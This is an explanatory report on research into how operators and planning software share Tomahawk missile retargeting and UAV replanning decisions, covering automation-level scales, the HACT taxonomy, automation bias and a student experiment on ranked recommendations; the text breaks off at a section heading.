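# Levels of human-automation collaboration in Tomahawk and UAV mission replanning

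## The replanning task and the ten levels of automation

Mission replanning means changing a military plan because the situation or the orders have changed, such as when a target moves, a missile fails or a commander reverses the priorities. Since the early 2000s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments in which an operator replans missions with planning software. In some experiments the software only sorts data, while in others it drafts a whole plan and waits for the operator to approve it. Most of the experiments concern either the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). The researchers wanted to know how the division of labour affects the quality of the plan and the operator's workload, and whether operators correct the software when it is wrong.

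### A missile that needs an operator after launch

The Tomahawk began as a strategic nuclear weapon and became a conventional land-attack missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. It was a "fire-and-forget" weapon, meaning that planners fixed the target before launch and nobody controlled the missile afterward. *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, 1995) described work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on a version with a two-way communications link. Missiles in flight would report their status, and a Tomahawk Strike Coordinator could divert, or "flex", one of them to another target.

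The laboratory built a prototype of the coordinator's screen. The coordinator watched a map and stepped in only when something departed from the plan. If a missile failed and left an aiming point with fewer missiles than the plan required, the screen listed ranked ways to recover, such as diverting another missile or launching a backup. In the early Macintosh version, the ranking was scripted rather than calculated. The designers put the recommendations in separate panels because they feared the coordinator would mistake a recommended action for the actual state of the strike.

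The Navy called the redirectable missile the Tactical Tomahawk. According to Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, the Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in a single strike and wanted missiles that could circle over an area until an operator sent them to an emergent target. An emergent target is an unplanned one that appears after the strike has begun. Their example is a surface-to-air missile launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. Someone then has to choose which missile to divert, a task called retargeting that had never been anyone's job before.

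Choosing a missile to redirect takes two steps. First, the operator or a computer must find the missiles that could be sent, which are those with enough fuel to reach the new target, the right warhead, and so on. This step follows fixed rules, and with 128 missiles in the air the search would overwhelm a person. Then someone must pick one of the candidates, and fixed rules don't settle that choice. Every missile already has a target, so diverting it may leave that target uncovered. An intelligence agency may have warned that a second emergent target will probably appear soon, which is a reason to hold a certain missile back. One candidate may be losing its communications. Cummings and Guerlain argue that a planning algorithm cannot in general take in such information. The operator's time is also limited, since each candidate stays available only for a certain period. Sometimes a higher authority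 names the missile, and the operator only has to carry out the order.

Designers of such systems usually start by observing experienced people at work. Cummings and Guerlain (2003), in *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, point out that this was impossible for the Tactical Tomahawk because neither the job nor its users existed yet. Much of the early evidence on retargeting therefore comes from mock-ups and from people who had never worked with missiles.

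### Assigning missiles and replanning for unmanned vehicles

Planners face a related problem before launch, when they must match a set of missions to a set of missiles on several ships. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used a version of this task with two hard constraints, which a plan may not break. Each missile had to have the navigation equipment and the type of warhead that its mission required. Soft constraints, which made one permissible plan better than another, were the mission's priority, the missile's probability of hitting its target, and the number of days until its ship was due back in port. There were more missions than missiles, so every plan left some missions out. The automated planner was a heuristic, a shortcut procedure that always respected the hard constraints but used only a few other criteria,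 and its plans were usually not the best available.

The third task is to redirect a group of unmanned vehicles while they work. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a simulation in which one operator commanded several types of vehicle that searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. All the targets were hidden at the start. An optimisation algorithm distributed across the vehicles proposed which tasks the group should take on. The operator could accept the proposal, reject it or try to change it, and the vehicles then divided the tasks among themselves. The planners in all three tasks followed fixed procedures written by their designers, rather than using models trained on data, and could weigh only the factors that the designers had included.

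All three tasks are forms of supervisory control. A person gives commands to a computer from time to time and receives feedback from it, while the computer controls the vehicle or weapon. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe UAV control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop handles navigation, bringing the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeping it out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so an operator who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission. The Tomahawk operator works only in the outermost loop, because the missile flies and navigates by itself.

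Three groups did most of the early work. Cummings and Guerlain began studying Tomahawk retargeting at the University of Virginia and were publishing on it by 2003. Cummings then moved to MIT, where the Humans and Automation Laboratory studied missile assignment and multi-vehicle control from the mid-2000s into the 2010s. A third group, which included Ruff and Draper and worked with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published experiments in 2002 and 2004 on one person supervising up to four UAVs. Cummings is an author of nearly all the Virginia and MIT studies, so agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than agreement between either set and the Air Force experiments.

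### The ten levels

Most of these researchers use a scale to describe how much of a decision the software takes over. The scale originated in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Wickens and colleagues revised it in a 1998 book on air traffic control, and Cummings and Guerlain applied the revised version to retargeting.

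Suppose forty missiles are in flight when an enemy launcher starts transmitting. Five of them have enough fuel and the right warhead to attack it, and the operator has four minutes to redirect one. The first six levels of automation would look like this.

| Level | What the computer does | The launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human takes all decisions and actions | The operator goes through the data on all forty missiles and works out alone which one to send |
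| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists all five missiles that could attack the launcher |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives down to a few | The screen lists only the two that the algorithm scores highest |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen recommends missile 12; the operator enters the command, for missile 12 or for another |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the human approves | The screen recommends missile 12, and the computer sends the command once the operator approves |
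| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then executes | The screen announces that missile 12 will divert in thirty seconds, and it does so unless the operator objects |

At levels 7 to 10, the computer acts without giving the operator a choice. At level 7 it redirects missile 12 and always informs the operator afterwards. At level 8 it informs the operator only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

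At level 5, called management by consent, the automation acts on its proposal only if the operator approves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues merge levels 4 and 5 under this name. At level 6, called management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator vetoes the proposal in time. The two differ when the operator does nothing. If the operator in the example is busy with another target, the launcher goes unattacked under management by consent, while under management by exception missile 12 is diverted from its original target without anyone having reviewed the choice.

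The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless an operator vetoes it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators had about fifteen seconds to veto a launch, and that crews typically left the system in automatic mode. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Investigators found false targets on the displays and poor training, so the short veto time was only one of several causes.

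It is safer to compare experiments by what the operator saw and could do than by the level of automation the researchers assigned. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, who assigned levels to other people's experiments after the fact, call their assignments approximate and open to interpretation. Levels are also assigned inconsistently in the Tomahawk work. In their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain label a display that ranks three recommended missiles "level 2", but elsewhere in the same paper they place a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4, and the wording of the scale seems to fit level 3. Cummings and colleagues use level 2 for a missile-assignment display that filters detailed data and recommends nothing.

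One system can also automate different steps to different degrees, which a single number does not show. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers set separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A retargeting system might find the five candidate missiles at level 7, giving the operator no say, and leave the choice among them at level 1. The MIT laboratory later rated each role separately: who generates solutions, who keeps the process moving and who makes the final choice.

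### Workload, situation awareness and automation bias

Workload is the mental demand that a task puts on the operator. Researchers commonly assume that people do best at a moderate load and worse when they have too little or too much to do, an assumption Cummings and colleagues take from the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908. The experiments measure workload mainly through operators' own ratings and through utilization, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks. Clare and colleagues had operators rate their workload from 1 to 5 after each session. An operator who is busy for nine minutes of a fifteen-minute session has a utilization of 60%, but the figure depends on what counts as busy. Clare and colleagues counted creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, answering chat messages and replanning. They did not count watching the map and thinking, so utilization can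 understate the effort of a person who works mostly by looking.

Endsley's 1995 definition divides an operator's situation awareness into three stages, which are perceiving the important cues, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how events will develop. In the launcher example, the operator notices the new target, understands that missile 12 can reach it, and foresees that redirecting the missile will leave its original target, a bridge, standing. Researchers have found situation awareness hard to measure. Interrupting a simulation to question the operator may disturb the task, and an operator who expects questions may behave differently. Researchers can instead ask operators to rate their own awareness, but Cummings and colleagues report that such ratings reflect how people judge themselves more than what they know.

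Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's solution while ignoring, or not looking for, evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links it to two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. An error of omission is a failure to act because the computer gave no prompt, as when the launcher is visible on the map but no alert sounds and the operator does nothing. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to divert missile 12 just after a message that its communications are failing. Most retargeting and assignment tasks can reveal only errors of commission, because the operator already knows that there is a decision to make.

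### How the experiments measure quality and tell modifying from ratifying

The standard for a good decision differs from task to task. Cummings and Guerlain's retargeting test had one correct missile for each scenario, so each answer was right or wrong, and they timed each decision with a stopwatch. Missile assignment has no single right answer, so Boussemart and colleagues scored each finished plan by the share of missions that received a missile, with higher-priority missions weighted more heavily, and by how well the chosen missiles met the other soft constraints. For the unmanned vehicles, Clare and colleagues recorded the percentage of the area searched, targets found, time spent tracking them and hostile targets destroyed. These percentages measure the combined performance of the operator, the planner and the vehicles, so a good planner can hide an operator's poor decision. Many earlier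 multi-UAV studies had no such figures. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that these studies generally counted performance as acceptable if expert observers thought it was.

An operator may ratify an automated solution, which means accepting it unchanged, or modify it. When the computer's recommendation is right, the final plan does not show whether the operator checked it, because an operator who checked every missile and one who checked none will make the same choice. Cummings and Guerlain therefore made some of the recommendations wrong. Their display was a table of missiles against targets, and for half of the participants the briefing contained intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top recommendation incorrect. Participants who chose it anyway had missed the intelligence or given it too little weight. Because people also make mistakes without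 a computer's help, each participant did one trial with recommendations and one without.

Other studies count how often operators ask the software for help. Boussemart and colleagues logged each call to the automatic matching function and searched the record of mouse actions for recurring sequences. In one typical sequence, operators browsed the data, selected an item and created a match by hand. In another, they chose a criterion, called the automatic match and evaluated the result. The sequences matter because the number of calls does not show whether operators accepted the results. A participant who requests a plan may submit it unchanged or swap two missiles first. Similarly, Clare and colleagues count a replan whenever the operator compares the algorithm's new plan with the current one, whether or not the operator then adopts it, so their replanning rate measures how often people looked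 at proposals.

The most direct evidence is the operator's edits, the differences between the computer's draft and the submitted plan. An edit proves that the operator did not simply approve the draft, but it may have made the plan worse. To find out, an experimenter has to score both the original draft and the final plan. A lack of edits is harder to interpret. The operator may have checked the draft and found nothing to improve, or had no time to check it, or the interface may have made changes too laborious to attempt.

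## Separating who generates a plan from who decides on it

A computer that hands an operator a finished plan may get the same number on the ten-level scale as one that builds the plan with the operator. Cummings and Bruni (2009), in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, considered the scale inadequate for planning work for this reason. In their reading, the levels mainly rank authority, meaning who makes the final decision. The levels deal only indirectly with who produces the solutions, and none describes a person and a computer constructing or modifying a solution together.

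The gap matters because an operator can best supply what the software lacks while it is still generating solutions. Cummings and Bruni give the example of bad weather that stops several aircraft from landing. Air traffic controllers need to know immediately which other airports are within fuel range, which can service each type of aircraft, and how much traffic each one expects. A computer can work this out much faster than they can. By changing the constraints and watching the solution change, controllers can then allow for something the software's designers left out. They couldn't repair a bad solution if they could only accept or reject it.

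Earlier scales had partly addressed this separation. Riley's two-dimensional scale (1989) rated information separately from authority, and Endsley and Kaber's ten-level list (1999) included a level for blended decision making. Cummings and Bruni objected that these scales did not detail how humans and automation collaborate, or how different attributes of one system could each have their own level.

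### The decision process and its three roles

Their alternative is the human-automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT), which Bruni and four colleagues introduced at a conference in 2007. It starts from a model of decision-making, which works as follows in the case of the enemy launcher that begins transmitting while forty missiles are in flight.

1. Data acquisition: sensors and status reports supply the launcher's position and each missile's fuel, warhead and condition.
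2. Analysis: the operator, the computer or both work through the data and produce elements of a solution, such as a list of the five missiles that could reach the launcher. If a fuel reading is out of date, they can ask for a new one.
3. First evaluation: they judge these elements and make sub-decisions, such as ruling out a missile whose communications are failing. They may then return to the analysis.
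4. Feasible solutions: they assemble what remains into complete solutions. One might be to divert missile 12, and another to divert missile 7 and launch a backup against its original target.
5. Second evaluation and selection: they compare the feasible solutions and choose one, or none.
6. Veto: whoever holds a veto can block the choice, in which case the process starts again.
7. Action: the system carries out the solution that survives.

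Cummings and Bruni divide this work among three roles. The generator produces feasible solutions, which includes analysing the data and evaluating partial solutions. The decider selects the final solution and holds a veto that nobody can override. The moderator keeps the process moving from beginning to end, for instance by starting it, prompting the operator for a sub-decision, or enforcing a time limit. Each role can be filled by a person, the computer, or both. HACT gives each role a level of collaboration from 2 to −2.

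| Level | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human does the work | The human makes the final decision, and the automation has no veto |
| 1 | Both contribute, the human more | Either can make the final decision, but only the human has a veto |
| 0 | Both contribute equally | Either can make the final decision, and both have a veto |
| −1 | Both contribute, the automation more | Either can make the final decision, but only the automation has a veto |
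| −2 | The automation does the work | The automation makes the final decision, and the human has no veto |

The minus sign marks the direction of the scale and is not a criticism of automation. A system's code lists the moderator, the generator and the decider in that order. Each role has five levels, so there are 125 possible codes.

### Reading the three-number code

One of Cummings and Bruni's examples is a route-planning tool. The operator chooses the start, the destination and every point between them, steering around restricted zones and hazards. The computer checks that the route stays within the fuel limit and raises an alert if the route enters a forbidden area. The tool's code is (2, 1, 2) because the operator sets the pace and makes the final decision alone, and generates most of the solution with some help from the computer. The tool has no obvious place on the ten-level scale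 because the computer helps, but only by checking a route the operator has drawn.

As an example of a highly automated system, they code the Patriot's automatic mode as (−2, −2, 1). The computer controls the timing and generates the only solution, and the operator has fifteen seconds to veto it and no other role. This is level 6 on the older scale.

Level 6 describes only the last step of such a process. Suppose two retargeting systems both announce that missile 12 will divert in thirty seconds unless the operator objects. In the first, the operator has already told the computer to exclude missiles that are aimed at high-priority targets or have failing communications. In the second, the computer has applied criteria fixed by its designers, and the operator learns of the choice only when the countdown begins. Both systems are at level 6, but their codes would be roughly (−2, 0, 1) and (−2,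 −2, 1). The first operator can use the thirty seconds to check whether the criteria still hold, while the second must first work out why the computer picked missile 12.

Cummings and Bruni also used the code to suggest changes to the Patriot, whose operators had failed to recognise friendly aircraft in the time available. They would keep the computer as moderator, because interception is urgent, but give the operator sole authority over the final decision and a larger part in generating solutions. This was an illustration, which they did not test. Fifteen seconds leaves little time for joint planning, and requiring the operator's approval instead of allowing a veto would not prevent a wrong launch if the operator mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

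The code can also hide differences between tools. Cummings and Bruni give the code (2, 1, 2) to both the route planner and a missile-assignment display that sorts tables, summarises the assignments and flags incompatible pairs. That display is one of three on which they tried out the taxonomy, whose codes differ only in the generator level. Someone still has to judge whether software deserves a 0 or a −1 for generating solutions, just as researchers had to judge which of the ten levels to assign.

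Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that HACT describes systems but does not prescribe designs. A designer can use it to locate a possible weakness in an existing system, but cannot calculate from a code how well a new one will perform. They did not know the relative importance of the roles, or whether any code is associated with poor results across different kinds of work. HACT also leaves out communication delays, the kind of information that people and computers exchange, and levels that change during use. A planner that takes over more of the work when its operator is busy would have several codes in one mission, and HACT has no rule for when to switch between them.

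The codes also omit transparency. An operator who sees the computer's reasons can question a plan more effectively than one who sees only the plan, yet both systems may have the same code. *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog between Autonomous Agent Developers and Human-Machine Interface Designers* (Hooper, Duffy and colleagues, 2015) later gave transparency its own five-step scale, from none to complete. It distinguishes transparency, which concerns how or why the software came to do something, from observability, which concerns what the software is doing.

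### The dispute over levels as a design tool

Cummings and Bruni wanted to improve the levels, but other critics wanted to abandon them. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense and found them of little help to designers. It objected mainly that the levels focus attention on the computer rather than on the collaboration between computer and operator. The levels also suggest that a vehicle works at one level throughout a mission, when in practice a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each of them differently. The task force argued that when the military services turned the levels into a roadmap for development, they pursued more sophisticated functions and ended up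 with brittle systems that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

The task force traced these roadmaps to a misunderstanding of Sheridan's early work. His levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given time during a mission, but later readers took them for successive stages of technical difficulty. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* likewise notes that the original 1978 paper was not meant to guide system design.

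In place of levels, the Defense Science Board task force proposed a framework for examining a design in three ways. Designers would ask whom each function serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how the division of labour changes between mission phases, and what trade-offs the design involves. For example, a system that carries out its existing plan very efficiently can leave its operators with a wrong plan that is hard to revise. The task force called the framework a starting point for the department to refine. HACT addresses the complaint about collaboration fairly well, since it rates what each party contributes. It does less to address the complaint that the division of labour changes during a mission, because it gives each system a single code.

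Researchers discussed this question in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber, who had helped write the ten-level list of 1999, opened the issue. He accepted much of the criticism of levels but wanted to refine the levels. Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that he wanted detailed accounts of how people respond at each level, so that designers could predict the effects on performance, workload and situation awareness.

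Jamieson and Skraaning made the sharpest reply in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation predicted how people performed. They separately analyzed the only four experiments that had used participants other than students, and added one of their own with licensed nuclear plant operators. For each outcome, they reported a rank correlation, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. Twelve of the fifteen correlations were 0. For performance on the main task in routine conditions, the correlation was 1 in a study of airline pilots, −0.82 in a study of UAV routing, and 0 in the other three studies.

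These figures are a reason to distrust any general rule that a given level of automation will produce a given result in skilled work. They are weaker evidence that the level makes no difference, because the ranking method relied on statistical significance and a small experiment could yield a 0 despite a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the method.

They also reported on practitioners' experience with levels. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. Pilots, however, select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, so the airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels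 useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than the response at one workshop, because the airlines had tried using levels before dropping them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report Kaber's defence of levels, which he considered handy. He was reluctant to discard the best tool human-factors researchers could offer designers before they had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor predictor any better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of his model of the trade-offs could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Christopher Miller (2017) thought Kaber had the order of work wrong, because researchers would need better models of how automation and its users interact before they could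 draw up good levels. Using the example of an automated e-mail filter, he argued that a single level misrepresents what such a system does and how it interacts with its users.

Sheridan himself doubted that the allocation of work between people and machines could become a science. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his expectation that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". According to Kaber, Cummings now saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, close to the limit she and Bruni had set for HACT nine years earlier. She proposed starting instead from the expertise a task demands and the uncertainty around it. In 2019, Kaber suggested using levels early, when designers are listing possible ways to divide the work, and other methods for detailed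 design and testing.

Military designers still use levels of automation. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, combines an eight-level scale derived from NASA's with team design patterns, which are reusable templates for dividing roles between people and automation. The scale covers four steps of a decision: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The paper applies this method to a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels, starting with two patterns. In one, at level 4, the automation proposes ranked tasks and the operator selects one. In the other, at level 6, the operator sets goals, and the automation generates tasks and starts on the best one before the operator can intervene.

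Two naval experts tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario of increasing time pressure, and neither pattern suited every situation. Van Tuijn and colleagues then built a mixed pattern in which the automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself, the operator chooses among ranked actions, and the vessels carry out routine manoeuvres automatically. After two more experts tried it, the researchers concluded that the preferred level depends on the step and the situation. That conclusion rests on the opinions of four people, and the researchers say they have not yet fully evaluated the mixed pattern's claimed benefits. One risk they list is that operators may misunderstand who is in control.

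Their treatment of safety-critical actions gives some grounds for that worry. In the mixed pattern, the system needs the operator's approval before it carries out such an action. In a more detailed pattern for the same vessels, it may also act if the operator doesn't veto the action before a visible countdown ends. Van Tuijn and colleagues assign level 4 to both rules, although the first is management by consent and the second allows management by exception. In HACT, the decider level would be 2 if the system had to wait for approval and 1 if it could act when the countdown ended.

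## Choosing which missile to redirect: filtered lists against ranked recommendations

When an emergent target appears, software can remove the missiles that cannot reach it and leave the operator to choose among the rest. It can also rank the remaining missiles and recommend one. Cummings and Guerlain had to decide between these designs for the Tactical Tomahawk's retargeting display. A ranking could save time, but an operator might follow it even when it was wrong. No experienced operators existed, so Cummings and Guerlain analysed the decision on paper and then tested both designs with students.

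### The decision ladder for retargeting

The decision ladder, which Rasmussen introduced in a 1976 study of process-plant operators, is a diagram of the mental activities in a decision and the knowledge each one produces. The left side runs up from an alert to an understanding of the situation, the top shows the judgement, and the right side runs down to the action. Researchers have since drawn ladders for hospital diagnosis, production scheduling and threat management on naval frigates. A ladder doesn't specify whether a person or a computer performs each activity, so designers can draw one before they divide the work between them.

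The upward side of Cummings and Guerlain's ladder for retargeting begins with news of the emergent target. Someone then checks which missiles are going to which targets and finds the candidates that meet the physical constraints. At the top, someone weighs the candidates and predicts what would follow from sending each one, which may take several rounds. On the downward side, someone chooses a missile, prepares the commands and sends them.

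People can skip rungs of the decision ladder. An experienced operator may recognise a familiar situation and act at once, and one whose superior has already named the missile can go straight from the alert to the commands. Cummings and Guerlain proposed treating automation as another such shortcut. When a computer takes over an activity, the activity still happens, but the operator no longer gains the knowledge that came from doing it. For each proposed shortcut, a designer can check whether the operator will need that knowledge later.

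Suppose the computer narrows forty missiles to the five that can attack an enemy launcher. The operator never learns why the other thirty-five were excluded, and seldom needs to. If the computer then picks missile 12, the operator also skips comparing the targets that each of the five would leave uncovered. The operator must still confirm that missile 12 is the right choice, which is hard without that comparison. Cummings and Guerlain expected automation bias to appear at this confirmation.

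They therefore favoured automatic filtering and ruled out letting the computer choose by itself. They could not tell from the ladder whether the computer should recommend a missile for the operator to accept or refuse. They also argued that filtering deprives the operator of no knowledge needed elsewhere, but this is true only while the missile data are correct. If a fuel reading is wrong, the software can drop a usable missile, and the operator has no reason to look for it.

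### The decision matrix and its ranking

Cummings and Guerlain designed a display called the decision matrix. Each row is a missile that the operator can redirect, and each column is a target in the strike. The table below is a simplified matrix with invented values.

| Missile | Launcher (emergent) | Bridge | Runway | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (9:30) ● | D | | (8:00) |
| 7 | (5:00) ◐ | (6:30) | D | |
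| 31 | (7:30) ○ | | (3:00) | D |
| 20 | | | D | |

A "D" marks the target to which a missile is flying. A time in brackets shows the minutes and seconds left to decide whether to switch the missile to that target, and an empty cell means that the missile cannot switch to it. In this example, the operator has nine and a half minutes to send missile 12 to the launcher, while missile 20 cannot go there at all. The real matrix highlighted the emergent target's column in red. Rows at the bottom showed how many missiles each target had been allocated, how many it required and any shortage. An operator could therefore see that missile 7 shares the runway with another missile, while missile 12 is the only one going to the bridge.

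The circles show how the missiles rank, from black for the best fit with the emergent target to white for a poor fit. The algorithm used fixed rules to rank them by time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and the target, whether the missile could loiter, and how much loitering time it had left. It had no input for intelligence warnings or reports of failing communications. Because each circle combines all the factors into one shade, an operator cannot tell from it why one missile ranks above another.

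Without the circles, the matrix is a filtered list with some supporting data. The computer does the same filtering in both versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the ranking.

### The experiment with 64 students

Cummings and Guerlain began with seventy undergraduates from a University of Virginia course on human-machine interfaces. The students trained for about an hour and a half, including a slide presentation and six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on the symbols and on reading the matrix. Six did poorly and left the experiment.

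The other 64 students each did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. In each trial they listened to a briefing, looked at a projected map of the missiles and targets, and marked their choice on a printed matrix while another student timed them. For half of them, the briefing for the trial with circles included the intelligence that made the top recommendation wrong. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the trials so that practice would not favour either display.

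Students decided significantly faster with the circles (p < .001). The effect was large, with the aid accounting for about 37% of the variation in decision time that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. However, Cummings and Guerlain do not state how many seconds the students saved. The candidates in their sample matrix had between six and ten minutes left, and saving a few seconds would hardly matter to an operator with that much time.

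The aid did not significantly affect accuracy (p = .222). In the trials with circles, students were less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024), but they took no longer to decide. A student who noticed the conflict would presumably have spent extra time comparing the other missiles, so many students may not have noticed it. This is weak evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference in time.

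Published accounts differ on the level of automation in each condition. Cummings and Guerlain assign level 1 to the matrix without circles and level 2 to the matrix with them. Cummings described the same experiment in a 2004 paper for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), but there she called the conditions levels 3 and 4. Level 1 is an odd label for either display, because level 1 means the computer gives no help, and the computer had already removed the unsuitable missiles from both.

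### Whether the errors were automation bias

Cummings and Guerlain report no trials in which students had the same conflicting intelligence but no circles, so their results don't show that the circles caused the errors. They compare wrong recommendations with right ones, but when the recommendation was wrong, students also had to remember an extra piece of intelligence from a spoken briefing and weigh it against the numbers in the matrix. That makes the problem harder with or without a computer's advice. Some of the students who chose the wrong missile may have followed the black circle, and others may have forgotten the intelligence or misjudged its importance.

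The statistical test is also a problem. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which takes two yes-or-no results from each person and checks whether the people whose results changed did so more often in one direction. That suits the comparison between trials with and without circles, because every student did both, but not the comparison between right and wrong recommendations. As they describe the experiment, each student did only one trial with circles, so half saw a right recommendation and the other half a wrong one. Fisher's exact test, or another test for separate groups, is the usual choice for such data. They plot more wrong answers after wrong advice, so the direction of the difference is clear, but the p-value of .024 is a doubtful measure of the evidence for it.

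The researchers wrote that their results did not establish cause and effect but suggested that the aid induced a bias, and that designers should change it or leave it out. Part of their confidence came from other research. They cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice during flight, which did include an unaided comparison. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots without an aid, and pilots with inaccurate advice did worse. They also cite a flight-planning study in which keeping a person in the loop did not guarantee a better plan. The icing experiment makes it more plausible that the circles misled some of the students, but it cannot show how many.

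The students' inexperience could have biased the result in either direction. After ninety minutes of training, they had little basis for judging the algorithm and may have deferred to it. Naval operators would know more about what an intelligence warning implies, but they would also use the aid for months and might stop checking it if it were nearly always right.

### How reliable a recommendation has to be

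An aid can mislead people when it is wrong and still improve their decisions on average, if it is right often enough. The break-even point is easy to derive. Let *r* be the proportion of cases in which the top recommendation is right. Let *a*₀ be operators' accuracy without the aid, *a*₁ their accuracy when the aid is right, and *a*₂ their accuracy when it is wrong. Their average accuracy with the aid is then

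*r* × *a*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *a*₂

The aid raises accuracy if this exceeds *a*₀. As long as operators do better with right advice than with wrong advice, rearranging gives

*r* > (*a*₀ − *a*₂) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

Cummings and Guerlain published their accuracy results as a chart and significance tests, without giving percentages, so the figures below are invented. Suppose operators choose correctly 80% of the time without the aid, 95% of the time with correct advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice. The break-even reliability, at which operators do equally well with and without the aid, is (.80 − .50) / (.95 − .50), or about .67. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 90.5% with an aid that is right 90% of the time, and fall to 72.5% with one that is right half the time.

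In the experiment, the recommendation was right for half of the students and wrong for the other half. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the circles, but that result applies to an aid too unreliable for any navy to buy. An aid that is usually right could still help, even if automation bias caused all of the students' errors.

The missing unaided comparison also affects the break-even point. The formula uses one figure for unaided accuracy, but the cases the algorithm gets wrong are probably harder for people too. Suppose, again with invented values, that unaided operators are right 80% of the time in ordinary cases and 55% of the time when intelligence complicates the choice. With the other values unchanged, the aid raises accuracy by 15 percentage points in ordinary cases and lowers it by 5 in complicated ones, so it improves overall accuracy whenever it is right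 more than a quarter of the time. Using the 80% figure for all cases would put the threshold at .67.

Operators may also check an aid less when they find that it is almost always right, which lowers their accuracy on the rare occasions when it is wrong. If that accuracy fell from 50% to 20% in the original example, the break-even reliability would rise from .67 to .80. Designers therefore can't assume that accuracy measured with an unreliable prototype will hold for a more reliable one.

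After their icing experiment, Sarter and Schroeder made a stricter recommendation, that designers show information without advice unless the advice is perfectly reliable. That standard is too strict if only average accuracy matters, since an imperfect aid can do better than none. It makes more sense when the harm from a wrong decision far outweighs the benefit of a right one. A misdirected missile is expensive, and its original target may survive. A recommendation can also save time, which matters because an operator with several emergent targets may lose some of the candidate missiles by deciding slowly.

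### Filtering without ranking

Cummings and Guerlain decided that their full prototype would find the candidate missiles automatically but not recommend one. The operator would see the matrix with its times but without the circles. They planned to reconsider a ranking after observing how people made their choices with the prototype. They thought it safer to start with the least automation of the choice itself because the weapon was new, with no operators and little data.

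The experiment gives this decision only moderate support. It showed a clear gain in speed and an uncertain loss in accuracy, and it tested only one kind of recommendation, shaded circles with no reasons given. The decision rests more on the argument that an algorithm will miss information that matters in combat. The value of *r* depends on how often that happens, which nobody could have measured for a weapon not yet in service.

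The prototype that Cummings (2004) describes in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* was a simulation on two screens. The right-hand screen showed a map, with a bar marking when each missile had launched, would hit and would run out of fuel. The left-hand screen held the decision matrix and a chat box. Some messages in the box reported general news or a missile's position and condition, while others required the operator to act or to reply to a superior.

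### How many missiles one operator can supervise

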